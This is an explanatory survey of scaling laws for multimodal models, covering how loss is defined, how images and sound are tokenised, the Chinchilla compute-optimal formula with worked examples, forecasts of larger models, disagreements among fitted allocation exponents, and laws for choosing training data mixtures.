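# Scaling trends in multimodal models, and how far training data can change what a model can do

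## What scaling laws measure in models that read text, images and sound

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how far a neural network's error will fall with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), more training data, or both. Researchers fit the formula to results from small models, then extend the curve to predict the error of a large model before paying to train it. The practice developed with text models and now covers multimodal models, which are single networks trained on more than one kind of data, usually text and images and sometimes sound.

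This section starts by defining "multimodal loss", "size N" and "early fusion", because two studies can use all three terms and mean different things by each.

### Predicting the next token

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and a program called a tokeniser splits the text into them. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token on the list. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

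For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), one given a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6, and one given a probability of one has a loss of zero. Scaling laws predict the average loss over many tokens, in nats per token, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven or eight equally likely tokens. Some papers call the loss "log-perplexity".

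Ideally, the loss is averaged over held-out data, which the model never trained on. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smoothed training loss instead. This is a reasonable substitute as long as the model trains on each token only about once, because it then predicts each token before learning from it.

### How a picture or a sound becomes tokens

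One method cuts an image into a grid of square patches and turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of the same length as the vectors for text tokens. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels and use patches of 14 by 14, so each image becomes 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. Wu and colleagues use patches of 32 by 32 and shrink any image that would need more than 1,536 of them, which limits the model's input to about 1.6 million pixels per image.

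The other method uses discrete codes. A separate tokeniser network replaces each piece of an image or sound with the number of an entry in a fixed list, much as a text tokeniser does with words. In Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, the image list has about 131,000 entries, the sound list has about 4,000, and each second of sound becomes 40 tokens, or 2,400 per minute.

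The choice between patches and discrete codes changes what the loss measures. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) feed in patches and apply the loss only to text tokens, so their multimodal loss measures how well a model predicts the words that go with a picture. With discrete codes, a model can also predict the picture or the sound, and the vision loss of Khandelwal and colleagues averages over image codes and the accompanying text. They estimate that the lowest reachable loss is 1.91 for text, 5.67 for vision and 4.36 for audio. Losses are comparable only between models that share a tokeniser and a test set, so these figures do not rank the three by difficulty. A uniform random guess among 131,000 possible tokens has a loss of 11.8 nats, while one among 4,000 has a loss of 8.3, and a different tokeniser would change all three estimates.

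### Encoders, and the two meanings of "fusion"

Most current multimodal models are encoder-based models, in which a separate vision network processes the picture before the language model receives it. An appendix to *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the parts of a typical example, the openly available Qwen2.5-VL family. A vision encoder turns image patches into feature vectors, a small connecting network converts those vectors into the language model's format, and the language model treats them like any other tokens in its context. Before the parts were combined, the encoder was trained separately to match pictures to captions, and the language model started as the text-only Qwen2.5.

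An encoder-free model has no separate vision network. A simple projection feeds image patches straight into the main network, which has to learn from raw pixels what a pretrained encoder would have supplied. Chen and colleagues built models with and without an encoder, using the same eleven sizes of language model, the same data and the same number of visual tokens per picture.

Fusion timing is a separate choice about when images or sound enter training, either at the first step (early fusion) or after a phase of text-only training (late fusion). Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, vary the timing but use a pretrained encoder throughout. Their early-fusion runs spread the image data over all of training, while their late-fusion runs concentrate it in a final phase.

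The literature uses "early fusion" and "late fusion" both for whether a model has a separate encoder and for when in training the data types are combined. Shukor and colleagues call encoder-free models "early fusion" and encoder-based models "late fusion". They train both kinds from scratch on all the data types at once, which they call "native" training, so their late-fusion models are early in timing. The encoders in these models also start untrained, unlike those in the models of Liew and colleagues. Wu and colleagues use "late fusion" for the whole conventional method of attaching a vision encoder to a finished language model.

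| | Pictures from the first step | Pictures after text-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-based | "late fusion" in Shukor and colleagues; "early fusion" in Liew and colleagues | "late fusion" in Liew and colleagues and in Wu and colleagues; Qwen2.5-VL |
| Encoder-free | "early fusion" in Shukor and colleagues; "native" in Wu and colleagues | two "continual pretraining" runs in Khandelwal and colleagues |

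The last cell doesn't quite fit, because a trained tokeniser produced the image codes, but the main network receives only code numbers and has to learn what they stand for.

### The three-term formula

The standard form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a DeepMind study of text models:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

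Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because the preceding words rarely determine the next one completely. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited size, since a network with N parameters cannot represent every pattern in the data. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too few examples. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains the three terms in much the same way.

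The size and data terms shrink as power laws, so each doubling of parameters or tokens reduces the corresponding term by a fixed fraction, and the absolute gains get smaller. With the 2022 exponents, that fraction is about 21% for parameters and about 18% for tokens. The constant term E stays the same in both cases.

For a worked example, take the two models at the centre of the 2022 study. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion. Their constants, before rounding, were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. Putting the two models into the formula gives, in nats per token:

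| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.6934 | 1.6934 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0852 | 0.0532 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.1423 | 0.2206 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9209 | 1.9672 |

Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lower its predicted loss by 0.03 nats, but its shorter training raises it by 0.08, so Chinchilla has the lower predicted loss. The floor makes up 88% of Chinchilla's predicted loss, and its builders could influence only the remaining 0.23 nats.

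These constants are out of date and unsuitable for planning a training run. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the study's figures and refitted the formula. The 2022 team confirmed that its original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The published paper had also rounded β to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% for a run of 100 billion tokens. The refit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, that means a floor of 1.817, a size term of 0.081 and a data term of 0.075, for a total of 1.974. The total changed by less than 3%, but the loss attributed to limited data nearly halved, so a fitted law can predict total loss quite reliably even when its split between the terms is rather uncertain.

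The form is also an empirical choice, and no derivation requires it. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula that fits one large collection of runs a little better, explaining 99.8% of the variation, compared with 99.5% for the standard form. Lovelace and colleagues point out that the standard form assumes no token repeats, so it counts a second pass over old data as new data. Multimodal studies often keep the three terms and fit separate constants for each kind of data.

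### Compute, and how to spend it

Parameters and tokens both cost computation. The usual approximation is

$$C = 6ND$$

where C counts floating-point operations (FLOPs), the single additions and multiplications that the hardware performs. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the way forward through the network. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs twice as much again, and two plus four makes six. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the shortcut with a detailed count for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the detailed count came to between 0.99 and 1.10 times the shortcut. By this rule, Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs and Gopher about 5.0 × 10²³, which is near enough the same budget.

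Multimodal models complicate these counts. A vision encoder processes its own tokens with its own parameters, so Shukor and colleagues add a separate term for it. Many recent models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, Shukor and colleagues define N as the number of active parameters. Wu and colleagues also count only active parameters but exclude the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into vectors. Khandelwal and colleagues count all parameters. Their 8.3-billion-parameter model activates 2.6 billion for each token, so its N could differ by a factor of about three between papers.

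With compute C fixed, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. One percent more parameters takes as much extra compute as one percent more tokens, so the best split is where either increase would lower the loss equally, or αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Substituting D = C/(6N) gives a best model size that grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β) is the allocation exponent. At a = 0.5, model size and data should grow at the same rate, and at higher values model size should grow faster. The 2022 constants give an exponent of about 0.46, and the refit gives 0.51.

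By the same condition, Gopher was trained on too few tokens for its size. With the 2022 constants, one percent more tokens would have lowered its loss about three and a half times as much as one percent more parameters. For Chinchilla, with the refitted constants, the two effects are almost equal. This agrees with what Besiroglu and colleagues found, that the best ratio was around 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The original fit had implied about 70.

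### Three things "performance" can mean

In most scaling papers, performance means loss on held-out data. People fit curves to this loss largely because it takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly.

It can also mean a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. On WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Chinchilla had a perplexity of 7.16 and Gopher 7.75. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, though Gopher did better in four subjects. Liew and colleagues argue that most vision benchmarks assume that a model can follow instructions, so a model that has only been pretrained can fail them even if its vision is good.

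The third meaning is practical usefulness, such as whether a model reads a particular company's invoices accurately enough at an acceptable price. Chinchilla was cheaper to run than Gopher because it was four times smaller, but neither its loss nor its test scores measure that saving.

### Three views and four questions

People who think loss is predictable point to the smoothness of the scaling curves. They argue that one can fit the constants on small runs and predict the loss of a far larger run, for images and sound as well as text. On this view, the main remaining problem is how to divide compute between model size (N) and the amount of training data (D).

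Others hold that the training data determines what a model can do. Loss is always an average over a chosen dataset, so the constants in a fitted scaling law are specific to that dataset. The same architecture will learn different things if the mixture weights (the share of training tokens from each source) change. The strong form of this view is that a developer can add, strengthen or withhold particular abilities by choosing the data.

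The third view is that architecture sets limits. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (Han, Saria and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise. If a processing step keeps only a fraction ρ of the information relevant to the answer, the floor rises from E to E + κ(1 − ρ)^μ, where κ and μ are constants, and more data cannot lower it. The law concerns transformations of data, but a model's input stage also transforms data, for example when it shrinks a picture until the small print blurs. In a weaker version of this view, more data does help, and architecture is a way to improve efficiency. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports that vision needs much more data than language and that a mixture-of-experts design reduces the mismatch.

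The views part on four questions:

- Does lower loss mean better benchmark scores? If it does, a forecast of loss is also a forecast of ability. If loss can fall on tokens that no task depends on, predictability is worth a good deal less.
- Does added data from a domain give a fixed model a new ability? The alternative is elicitation, where the extra training only brings out something the model could already do. The architecture view also predicts tasks on which neither will happen.
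- Do past trends forecast the next generation of models? A curve describes one recipe, and developers keep changing the recipe.
- Can the choice of training data control capabilities? Data filtering removes chosen material before training so that the model does not learn it. For that to work, the ability has to depend on the missing material, and the model must be unable to piece it together from the rest.

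## The case that loss falls predictably with model size and data

The claim that loss is predictable covers only larger models trained with the same recipe on the same kind of data. Its defenders point out that curves of the same shape keep appearing in new kinds of data, and that forecasts made before a large model was trained have usually come within a percent or two of its actual loss.

### From text to images and sound

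Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers on images, video, images paired with text, and mathematics problems. In every case the loss fell along a power law towards a constant floor. The best model size also grew with compute at nearly the same rate in every domain, with an exponent of about 0.7. Later work has generally supported the power law but not the common exponent.

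Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language-Image Learning*, studied scaling in contrastive models, which learn to tell each picture's caption from other captions instead of predicting tokens. With up to two billion public image-text pairs, the models' errors in classifying and retrieving images fell along power laws. OpenAI's models, which had the same architecture but different training data, improved faster on classification and more slowly on retrieval, an early sign that the slope of a scaling curve depends partly on the data.

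In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues trained single models on pairs of data types, including speech, images and code. They described the loss on a pair as the average of each type's separate scaling law, plus a correction for how much the types helped or hindered each other.

### Finding the best model size for a budget

Wu and colleagues used two standard methods to estimate how large a model should be for a fixed compute budget. They trained mixture-of-experts models of six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, on 250 billion text tokens each. They also included 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens from captioned images and web documents with pictures. The ratio r of multimodal to text tokens was thus 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

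The first method uses IsoFLOP profiles, which compare models of different sizes at equal compute:

1. Fix a budget, say 10²⁰ FLOPs. By the rule C = 6ND, this pays for 235 billion tokens with the 71-million-parameter model, 49 billion with the 340-million one, and only 5.6 billion with the 3-billion one.
2. Read each model's loss at that token count from its training curve.
3. Plot the losses against the logarithm of model size. The points form a shallow U. Models on the left are too small to use all the data they get, and those on the right have seen too little of it.
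4. Fit a parabola to the points. Its lowest point gives the best size for that budget, and dividing the budget by six times that size gives the best number of tokens.
5. Repeat for many budgets and plot best size against budget, with both axes logarithmic. The slope of the line through these points is the allocation exponent.

The second method, the training-curve envelope, starts from a plot of every model's loss against the compute it has used so far. Small models improve first and then flatten out, and larger ones overtake them one after another. At each compute budget, the researcher records the size of the model with the lowest loss. A line through those sizes gives a second estimate of the exponent. The envelope also gives the lowest loss any model reached at each budget, and people usually draw the scaling curve by fitting a power law to these losses.

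Both methods use the same training runs, so agreement between them is only a check on the fitting, and they do not always agree. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with models of the same six sizes, reports a text exponent of 0.649 from IsoFLOP profiles and 0.578 from the envelope. With 100 times the compute, the IsoFLOP exponent implies a model about 20 times larger, and the envelope exponent implies one about 14 times larger. One likely reason for the difference is that the envelope can only pick from the six existing sizes, while a parabola fitted to an IsoFLOP profile can have its minimum between them.

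The loss curve was steadier. In the follow-up, the lowest text loss fell toward a fitted floor of 1.83 nats as compute increased. The decay exponent was 0.198, so each tenfold increase in compute removed about 37% of the loss above that floor.

### What it costs to add images

In the first study, the IsoFLOP exponent for text, which describes how the best model size grows with compute, stayed near 0.65 whatever the share of multimodal data. For the multimodal loss, which covers only the words in the image-text material, the exponent fell from 0.686 to 0.622 as that share rose from 0.1 to 0.3. As the share rises, then, extra compute should go a little more towards tokens and a little less towards model size. With 100 times the compute, the best model would be about 24 times larger at the lower share and 18 times larger at the higher one. The envelope method gave a change in the same direction,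 but the change is about as big as the gap between the two methods, so its direction is better supported than its size.

Wu and colleagues then worked out how much extra compute a developer needs to add images without making the model worse at text. They fitted the text loss for all four mixtures with one formula:

$$L_{\text{text}} = E + \left(\frac{K_r}{C_{\text{text}}}\right)^{\beta}$$

C_text is the compute spent on text tokens. The floor E and the exponent β are the same for every mixture. Only the constant K_r, measured in FLOPs, depends on the ratio r. Two mixtures reach the same text loss when they have the same K_r/C_text, so K_r/K_0 is the text compute a mixture needs relative to text-only training. Multiplying this ratio by 1 + r adds the compute spent on multimodal tokens.

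| Multimodal tokens per text token | Text compute needed, relative to text-only training | Extra total compute to match the text-only loss | Extra total compute if model size and text tokens stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 4.7% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.915 | 9.8% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.899 | 16.9% | 30% |

The last two columns differ because the mixed models needed 5 to 10% less text compute to reach the same text loss. This reduction offset part of the compute used to train on the multimodal data.

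That saving probably came mostly from the captions and surrounding prose rather than the pictures. For their follow-up, Wu and colleagues trained matched pairs of models at a ratio of 0.3. One model in each pair received the images, while the other received the same text with a blank filler token in place of each image patch. Their losses on plain text differed by between −0.1% and +0.13%, and by almost nothing on average.

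The compensation rule also depends on small differences in loss. With a decay exponent near 0.2, a 10% saving in text compute changes the loss above the floor by about 2%. The rule also assumes that all mixtures share the same floor and exponent. If the exponent varied with the mixture, the percentage of extra compute needed would change as models grew. The rule compares the best models at each compute budget, so a developer who keeps the old model size may not recover the text loss with the stated amount of extra compute.

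The matched pairs provide one result about images that supports the predictability view. Hiding the pictures raised the loss on the accompanying words by about 3% at the smallest compute budget and 8% at the largest. This increase roughly followed a power law in compute, so the benefit of seeing the pictures also grew at a regular rate over the range tested.

### Forecasts of larger models

A formula with five adjustable constants can fit many smooth curves, so a good fit to completed runs is weak evidence that loss is predictable. Predicting the loss of a model left out of the fit is a harder test.

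Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models. They fitted the three-term formula directly to the losses of models with up to about 4 billion parameters, without using parabolas. For their encoder-free models, the fit gave α = 0.301 and β = 0.335, averaged over captions, documents with images, and plain text. These values imply an allocation exponent of about 0.53. Fitting each kind of data separately gave exponents of 0.520, 0.532 and 0.525. The formula predicted the losses of an 8-billion-parameter model with an average error of 0.55%, slightly lower than its average error on the runs used to fit it.

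They also fitted loss against compute alone, with no floor on the loss. Ten times the compute cut the loss by about 13% on captions, 10% on documents with images and 9% on plain text. The average for these models, which read images as well as text, was about 11%, almost the same as the rate reported for the text-only model GPT-3.

The individual constants were much less certain. Shukor and colleagues refitted the formula 100 times on random resamples of their runs, and the allocation exponent varied with a standard deviation of 0.088. One standard deviation either side of the average spans 0.455 to 0.631. With 100 times the compute, the best model would be 8 times larger at the low end of that range and 18 times larger at the high end. Fits to the same data can therefore predict loss to within a percent but leave the best model size uncertain by a factor of about two.

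Khandelwal and colleagues set a harder test by changing several things at once. They fitted their law, which includes terms for how data types interact, to models with up to 8.3 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens. They then trained a model with 12.6 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, with a much larger share of text than in most of the mixtures used for the fit. The law's loss forecasts were off by 2.5% for text, 0.1% for vision and 2.1% for audio. In two other tests, they took a finished text-only model and trained it further on mixed data. Five of those six forecasts were within 1.7%, but the forecast for text loss after a phase in which 80% of the tokens were images or sound was 6.7% too low. The model had lost some of its ability to predict text, and the law had no term for this loss because it was fitted to models trained from scratch.

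All these forecasts look more accurate when their errors are given as percentages of total loss, because most of that total is a floor that training cannot reduce. The 2.5% error on text was 0.061 nats, but the model's loss was only about 0.52 nats above the fitted floor. The error was therefore about 12% of the loss that training can change. The audio error is about the same when measured this way.

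### Forecasting the whole training run

An ordinary scaling law gives only the loss at the end of training. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, extends it to every point during training. The study builds on an earlier finding called scaling collapse, which concerns the loss curves of models of different sizes, each trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. Each curve shows a model's loss against the fraction of its training completed, with the losses rescaled so that the curve ends at 1. With suitable training settings, the curves lie almost on top of one another.

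One shared curve, Φ(x), therefore describes the shape of training for the whole family, and the ordinary scaling law supplies the final loss of each model. Together they give

$$L(x) = (1 - \Phi(x))\,L_0 + \Phi(x)\,L_{\text{end}}$$

where x is the fraction of training completed, L_end is the final loss from the scaling law, and L_0 is a fitted constant. Φ reaches 1 at the end of training, so L(1) is simply L_end. Earlier on, Φ is larger. Where it is 1.5, for example, the loss is one and a half times as far from L_0 as it will be at the end. One consequence is that loss halfway through training follows a power law in compute with the same exponent as the final loss, so researchers can use every saved checkpoint to fit the law, where older methods used only the last.

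In the main test, Bu and colleagues used text models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters to forecast the entire loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model. The forecast stayed within 0.5% of the actual loss throughout and was off by 0.16% on average. Much of that accuracy came from ignoring the first few hundred training steps and fitting L_0 freely. Earlier versions of the method, which lacked one or both of these adjustments, had average errors of 0.71% and 1.06% on the same task.

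They also trained multimodal models with 1.5 to 8 billion active parameters. These models predict text token by token but generate images by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. The image loss is therefore a different quantity from the text loss. The curves for the text loss, the image loss and their weighted sum all collapsed, so the regularity does not seem to depend on next-token prediction.

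In the longest extrapolation, Bu and colleagues used loss curves that Microsoft had published for a series of models leading up to MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active. They took Microsoft's published formula for the models' final losses as given. They fitted the shared curve to the smaller models and to the first 3 of MAI-Base-2's 95 checkpoints, then forecast the other 92. The average error was 0.34%, and the forecast of the final loss, at about 130 times the compute of the largest smaller model, was within 0.3%.

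The forecast also holds up under a stricter measure, which compares its error with the predicted fall in loss. By Microsoft's formula, loss should fall from about 0.95 for the largest of the smaller models to 0.80 for MAI-Base-2. The 0.3% error in the final figure is less than 2% of that fall. Although the forecast was made after MAI-Base-2 already existed, it is the best single piece of evidence that loss remains predictable at very large scale.

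The curves collapse only if the number of tokens per parameter and the shape of the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the training adjustments are at each stage, are the same across the family. The recommended peak learning rate falls with the square root of the number of training steps. Very small models fit less well. Bu and colleagues also applied the method to DataDecide, a public collection of models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. On one of its 25 training datasets, average errors ranged from 0.3% to 1.3% depending on the test set, and the worst single errors reached nearly 7%.

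### Why the fitted numbers disagree

The main objection is that a law of nature should give every study the same exponent, and these studies get different ones. Khandelwal and colleagues compare their exponents with earlier ones. They get 0.50 for both text and vision, which agrees well with 0.46 for Chinchilla, 0.51 for an earlier mixture-of-experts text study, and 0.53 for the vision models of Shukor and colleagues. For audio they get 0.62, while SODA, an earlier study of audio models, got 0.37. Adding the other results in this section widens the spread.

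| Study and data | Parameters counted | Allocation exponent | Growth in best model size for 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and colleagues, text | all | 0.50 | 10 times |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, vision | all | 0.50 | 10 times |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, audio | all | 0.62 | 17 times |
| SODA, audio | dense model | 0.37 | 5.5 times |
| Shukor and colleagues, dense encoder-free models | all | 0.53 | 11 times |
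| Shukor and colleagues, mixture-of-experts | active | 0.36 | 5 times |
| Wu and colleagues, text, IsoFLOP | active, without embeddings | 0.65 | 20 times |

The two mixture-of-experts results in the last rows are the hardest to reconcile with the view that loss falls predictably. Both studies trained encoder-free models on images and text and counted active parameters, meaning those each token uses (in a dense model, all of them). But one implies that most extra compute should go to data, and the other that most should go to model size. Their recipes differed a lot. Shukor and colleagues used 8 experts and sent each token to one, while Wu and colleagues used 128 and sent each token to eight. The optimisers, learning-rate schedules and fitting methods also differed. Nobody has yet varied all these factors one at a time to find out which matters.

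For audio, the disagreement affects how large a model a developer would build and how much data it would need. With 100 times the compute, an exponent of 0.62 implies a model 17 times larger and about 6 times as much audio, while 0.37 implies a model 5.5 times larger and about 18 times as much audio, which may not exist. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that their exponent is higher because they used mixture-of-experts models, where SODA used dense ones, and because their audio data was cleaner and carried more information per token.

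The number of model sizes in the fit may be another reason, according to their appendix. They refitted the law using only their smallest models and tested it on the largest. The allocation exponents below follow from their fitted values of α and β.

| Model sizes in the fit | α for audio | β for audio | Allocation exponent | Worst audio error on the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.25 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 8.3% |
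| 3 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 6.9% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 4.1% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 2.0% |

With only three model sizes, their data would have given an exponent of 0.37, the same as SODA's. That may be a coincidence, but it shows how easily a fit to too few sizes can produce such a number. With four or more sizes, the exponent settles at 0.62, even though α and β keep changing. Their vision exponent is also a little uncertain, because the main table gives α as 0.50 but the appendix gives 0.568, which would lower the allocation exponent from 0.50 to 0.47.

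Differences in how parameters are counted explain part of the spread. Khandelwal and colleagues include embeddings in N, and these make up 45% of their smallest model but only 13% of their largest. If they counted only active parameters outside the embeddings, as Wu and colleagues do, their text exponent would rise from 0.50 to about 0.54, still well short of 0.65.

There was a similar dispute over text models. In 2020, an OpenAI team put the exponent for text at 0.73, and two years later Hoffmann and colleagues put it near 0.5. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the higher figure and traced the gap to three causes. The OpenAI team had left the network's last layer out of its compute count, used too long a warm-up for small models, and not tuned the optimiser separately for each size. Correcting these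 brought the two results into agreement. Wu and colleagues also leave the embeddings out of their count, which may have raised their exponent for the same reason.

Choosing the wrong exponent raises loss less than the multiples in the table might suggest, because the U-shaped IsoFLOP curve is nearly flat around its minimum. If the audio law of Khandelwal and colleagues is right, a developer who scales up compute a hundredfold using an exponent of 0.37 ends up with a model about three times too small. Its loss above the floor is then about 11% higher than necessary, which adds only one or two percent to the total loss. Still, a model of the right size could have reached the same loss with about 60% of the compute, saving a lot of money on a large training run. The flatness also helps explain why studies can forecast loss so well yet disagree about the best model size, since small errors in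 the measured losses move the curve's minimum a long way.

Han and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that any reversible re-encoding of the data preserves both the scaling exponents and the loss floor, because a predictor for the original data can do equally well on the transformed data by first undoing the transformation. In their experiments with text, images and speech, reversible scrambling left the scaling curves nearly unchanged, while coarse rounding that discarded information made them flatten out early. However, the argument concerns what a predictor could achieve in principle, and is less informative about what a network will learn in practice. Encryption, for example, is reversible, but a network would learn next to nothing from well-encrypted text. Image tokenisers also usually discard some detail, so the argument gives no reason to expect two studies with different tokenisers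 to find the same constants.

Khandelwal and colleagues accept most of the objection. They describe their work as a framework for fitting laws to a particular setting. They expect the ranking of models and mixtures to carry over to other settings, but they expect the constants to change with the tokeniser, the quality of the data and the design of the mixture-of-experts. On this view, another laboratory can reuse the method but not the numbers. The reply is fair and fits the evidence, since the accurate forecasts all came from laws fitted to the same family of models. But it means that prediction takes much more computation, because a developer who changes the recipe has to train a new set of small models first instead of using published exponents. Khandelwal and colleagues needed 268 training runs for this, which took about 300,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's GH200 chips.

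## The case that the training mixture decides what a model learns

Developers change the training data more often than almost any other part of the recipe. People who think the data mixture decides what a model learns argue that a scaling law can cover the mixture too. They say that, with the architecture fixed, small runs can predict how much the text loss and the image loss will change when a tenth of the tokens are moved from text to images.

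### Putting the mixture into the formula

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, added the mixture to the three-term formula. Some of them had worked on the earlier study of 457 native multimodal models, and their multimodal experiments use the same encoder-free design. The training data comes from several domains, in this case plain text, documents with images, and captioned images. Domain i supplies a share h_i of the tokens, its mixture weight, and the weights add up to 1. For a chosen kind of test data, the simpler of their two laws is

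$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i h_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The constant C_i measures how useful domain i is for the test data, and γ_i sets how quickly that usefulness levels off as the domain's share grows. If γ_i were 0.2, a 10% share would provide 63% of what domain i could contribute at a 100% share. This law is called additive because the mixture has its own term, separate from the terms for model size and data, so the best mixture is the same for every model size and training length. The second law, called joint, also lets A and B depend on the domains' shares, so the best mixture can change with scale. With three domains, the additive law has 11 constants for each kind of test data and the joint law has 17.

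To test the laws, Shukor and colleagues fitted them to models with 106 to 932 million parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens with about 30 mixtures at each size. They then predicted the losses of models with 2.3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on up to 160 billion tokens with new mixtures. The joint law's average error was 0.37% on text, 0.42% on documents with images and 0.95% on captions. The additive law was almost as accurate. Accuracy varied more in their other experiments. With seven text domains, the additive law was off by 0.3% on one web collection and 4.5% on Wikipedia. In a study of vision encoders, both laws were off by about 6% on synthetic captions.

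They also used the laws to choose the weights that would give the lowest average of the three multimodal losses. The chosen mixtures reached lower average losses than equal weights, the weights used in earlier papers, and a set of random mixtures. This held at 8 billion parameters, even though the laws were fit only to models below 1 billion. According to the joint law, larger models should get more text, and longer runs should get fewer documents with images. These adjustments hardly mattered in practice, since the additive law's single mixture did about as well.

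The small runs took 3.7 × 10²² FLOPs in total, nearly five times the compute of one 8-billion-parameter run at 160 billion tokens. Much of that compute went to checking the law, since about ten mixtures were enough to fit it for three domains. Commercial training runs also use far more than 160 billion tokens, so the fit would take much less compute relative to the run itself.

Every mixture used to fit the law gave each domain at least 10% of the tokens, so the law's predictions for leaving a domain out completely are extrapolations. The law also assumes unlimited fresh data from every domain, but developers often run out of fresh image and sound data.

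### Sharing a model between text, images and sound

Khandelwal and colleagues built scarcity into their law, along with two ways in which one kind of data can affect the loss on another. For modality m (text, vision or audio), the loss is

$$L_m = E_m + \frac{A_m}{\left[N\,e^{c_m(1-h_m)}\right]^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{B_m}{\left[U_m\,\varphi_m(r_m)\,e^{\sum_{k\neq m} v_{k\to m}h_k}\right]^{\beta_m}}$$

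This is the standard formula with N and D replaced by effective amounts. U_m is the number of unique tokens of modality m, and r_m is the number of times the model trains on them. If a model trains on one modality and repeats no data, the extra factors all equal 1 and the formula reduces to the standard one.

The first change is to the model's effective size. When other data makes up a share 1 − h_m of training, the model behaves for modality m as if it had only N·exp(c_m(1 − h_m)) parameters. The fitted coefficient c_m is negative for all three modalities, so sharing reduces effective size in each case. The table shows this effect for a modality with 10% of the tokens, and its last two rows are calculated from the fitted constants.

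| At a 10% share | Text | Vision | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity coefficient c | −0.46 | −0.85 | −1.87 |
| Effective model size | 0.66N | 0.47N | 0.19N |
| Effective size of an 8.3-billion-parameter model | 5.5 billion | 3.9 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Increase in the loss from limited size | 15% | about 50% | 73% |

The effect on loss is milder than the effect on size because the size term shrinks slowly as models grow. Audio still suffers most.

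Effective size is used only for accounting, and no fixed part of the network is reserved for audio. Khandelwal and colleagues counted which experts (the subnetworks of a mixture-of-experts model) each kind of token used and found almost identical patterns. On a scale from 0 (same use) to 1 (no overlap), text and vision differed by 0.003 to 0.004 in the largest models. So the modalities seem to compete inside the same experts. Training may cause some of this overlap, because it includes a penalty that pushes the model to spread tokens evenly over the experts.

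### How much a repeated picture is worth

The second change discounts repeated data, using the function

$$\varphi(r) = 1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/R^{*}}\right)$$

The first pass over the data counts in full, each further pass adds less, and the total can never exceed 1 + R*. The fitted R* was 1.00 for vision and 1.76 for audio, so repeating the same data can teach a model at most about as much as 2.0 passes' worth of fresh data for vision, or 2.76 for audio. For vision, the second pass is worth 63% of a pass over new data, the third 23% and the fifth 3%. For audio, the third is worth 43% and the fifth 14%.

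Khandelwal and colleagues also measured the effect directly and found that, in the larger models, five passes over 5 billion vision tokens gave a worse loss than one pass over 15 billion fresh ones. Five passes over 5 billion audio tokens did about as well as 10 billion fresh ones, a little worse than the formula implies. In the smallest models, repeated and fresh pictures worked almost equally well, probably because the models were too small to use the extra variety.

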